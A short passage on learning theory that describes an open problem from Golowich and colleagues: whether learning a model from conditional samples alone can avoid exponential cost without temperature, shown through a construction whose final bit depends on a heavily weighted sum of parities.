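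Golowich and colleagues' second open problem is whether a learner with only conditional samples can avoid the exponential complexity without relying on temperature. They give a reason to doubt that this will be easy to answer. Suppose a model writes n random bits followed by one whose logit is a sum of d parities multiplied by a large number. The last bit is almost certainly 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a learner with samples gets only the sign of the sum, while one with logit queries can read off its value. If the sum consists of three parities with equal weights, for example, each sample shows only the majority value of the three, and the learner has to find the three hidden subsets of bits from these majorities.

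An efficient algorithm for the general problem that is accurate enough to handle such extreme logits would also learn every function of this kind from queries. Whether any efficient algorithm can do that appears to be an open question in learning theory.
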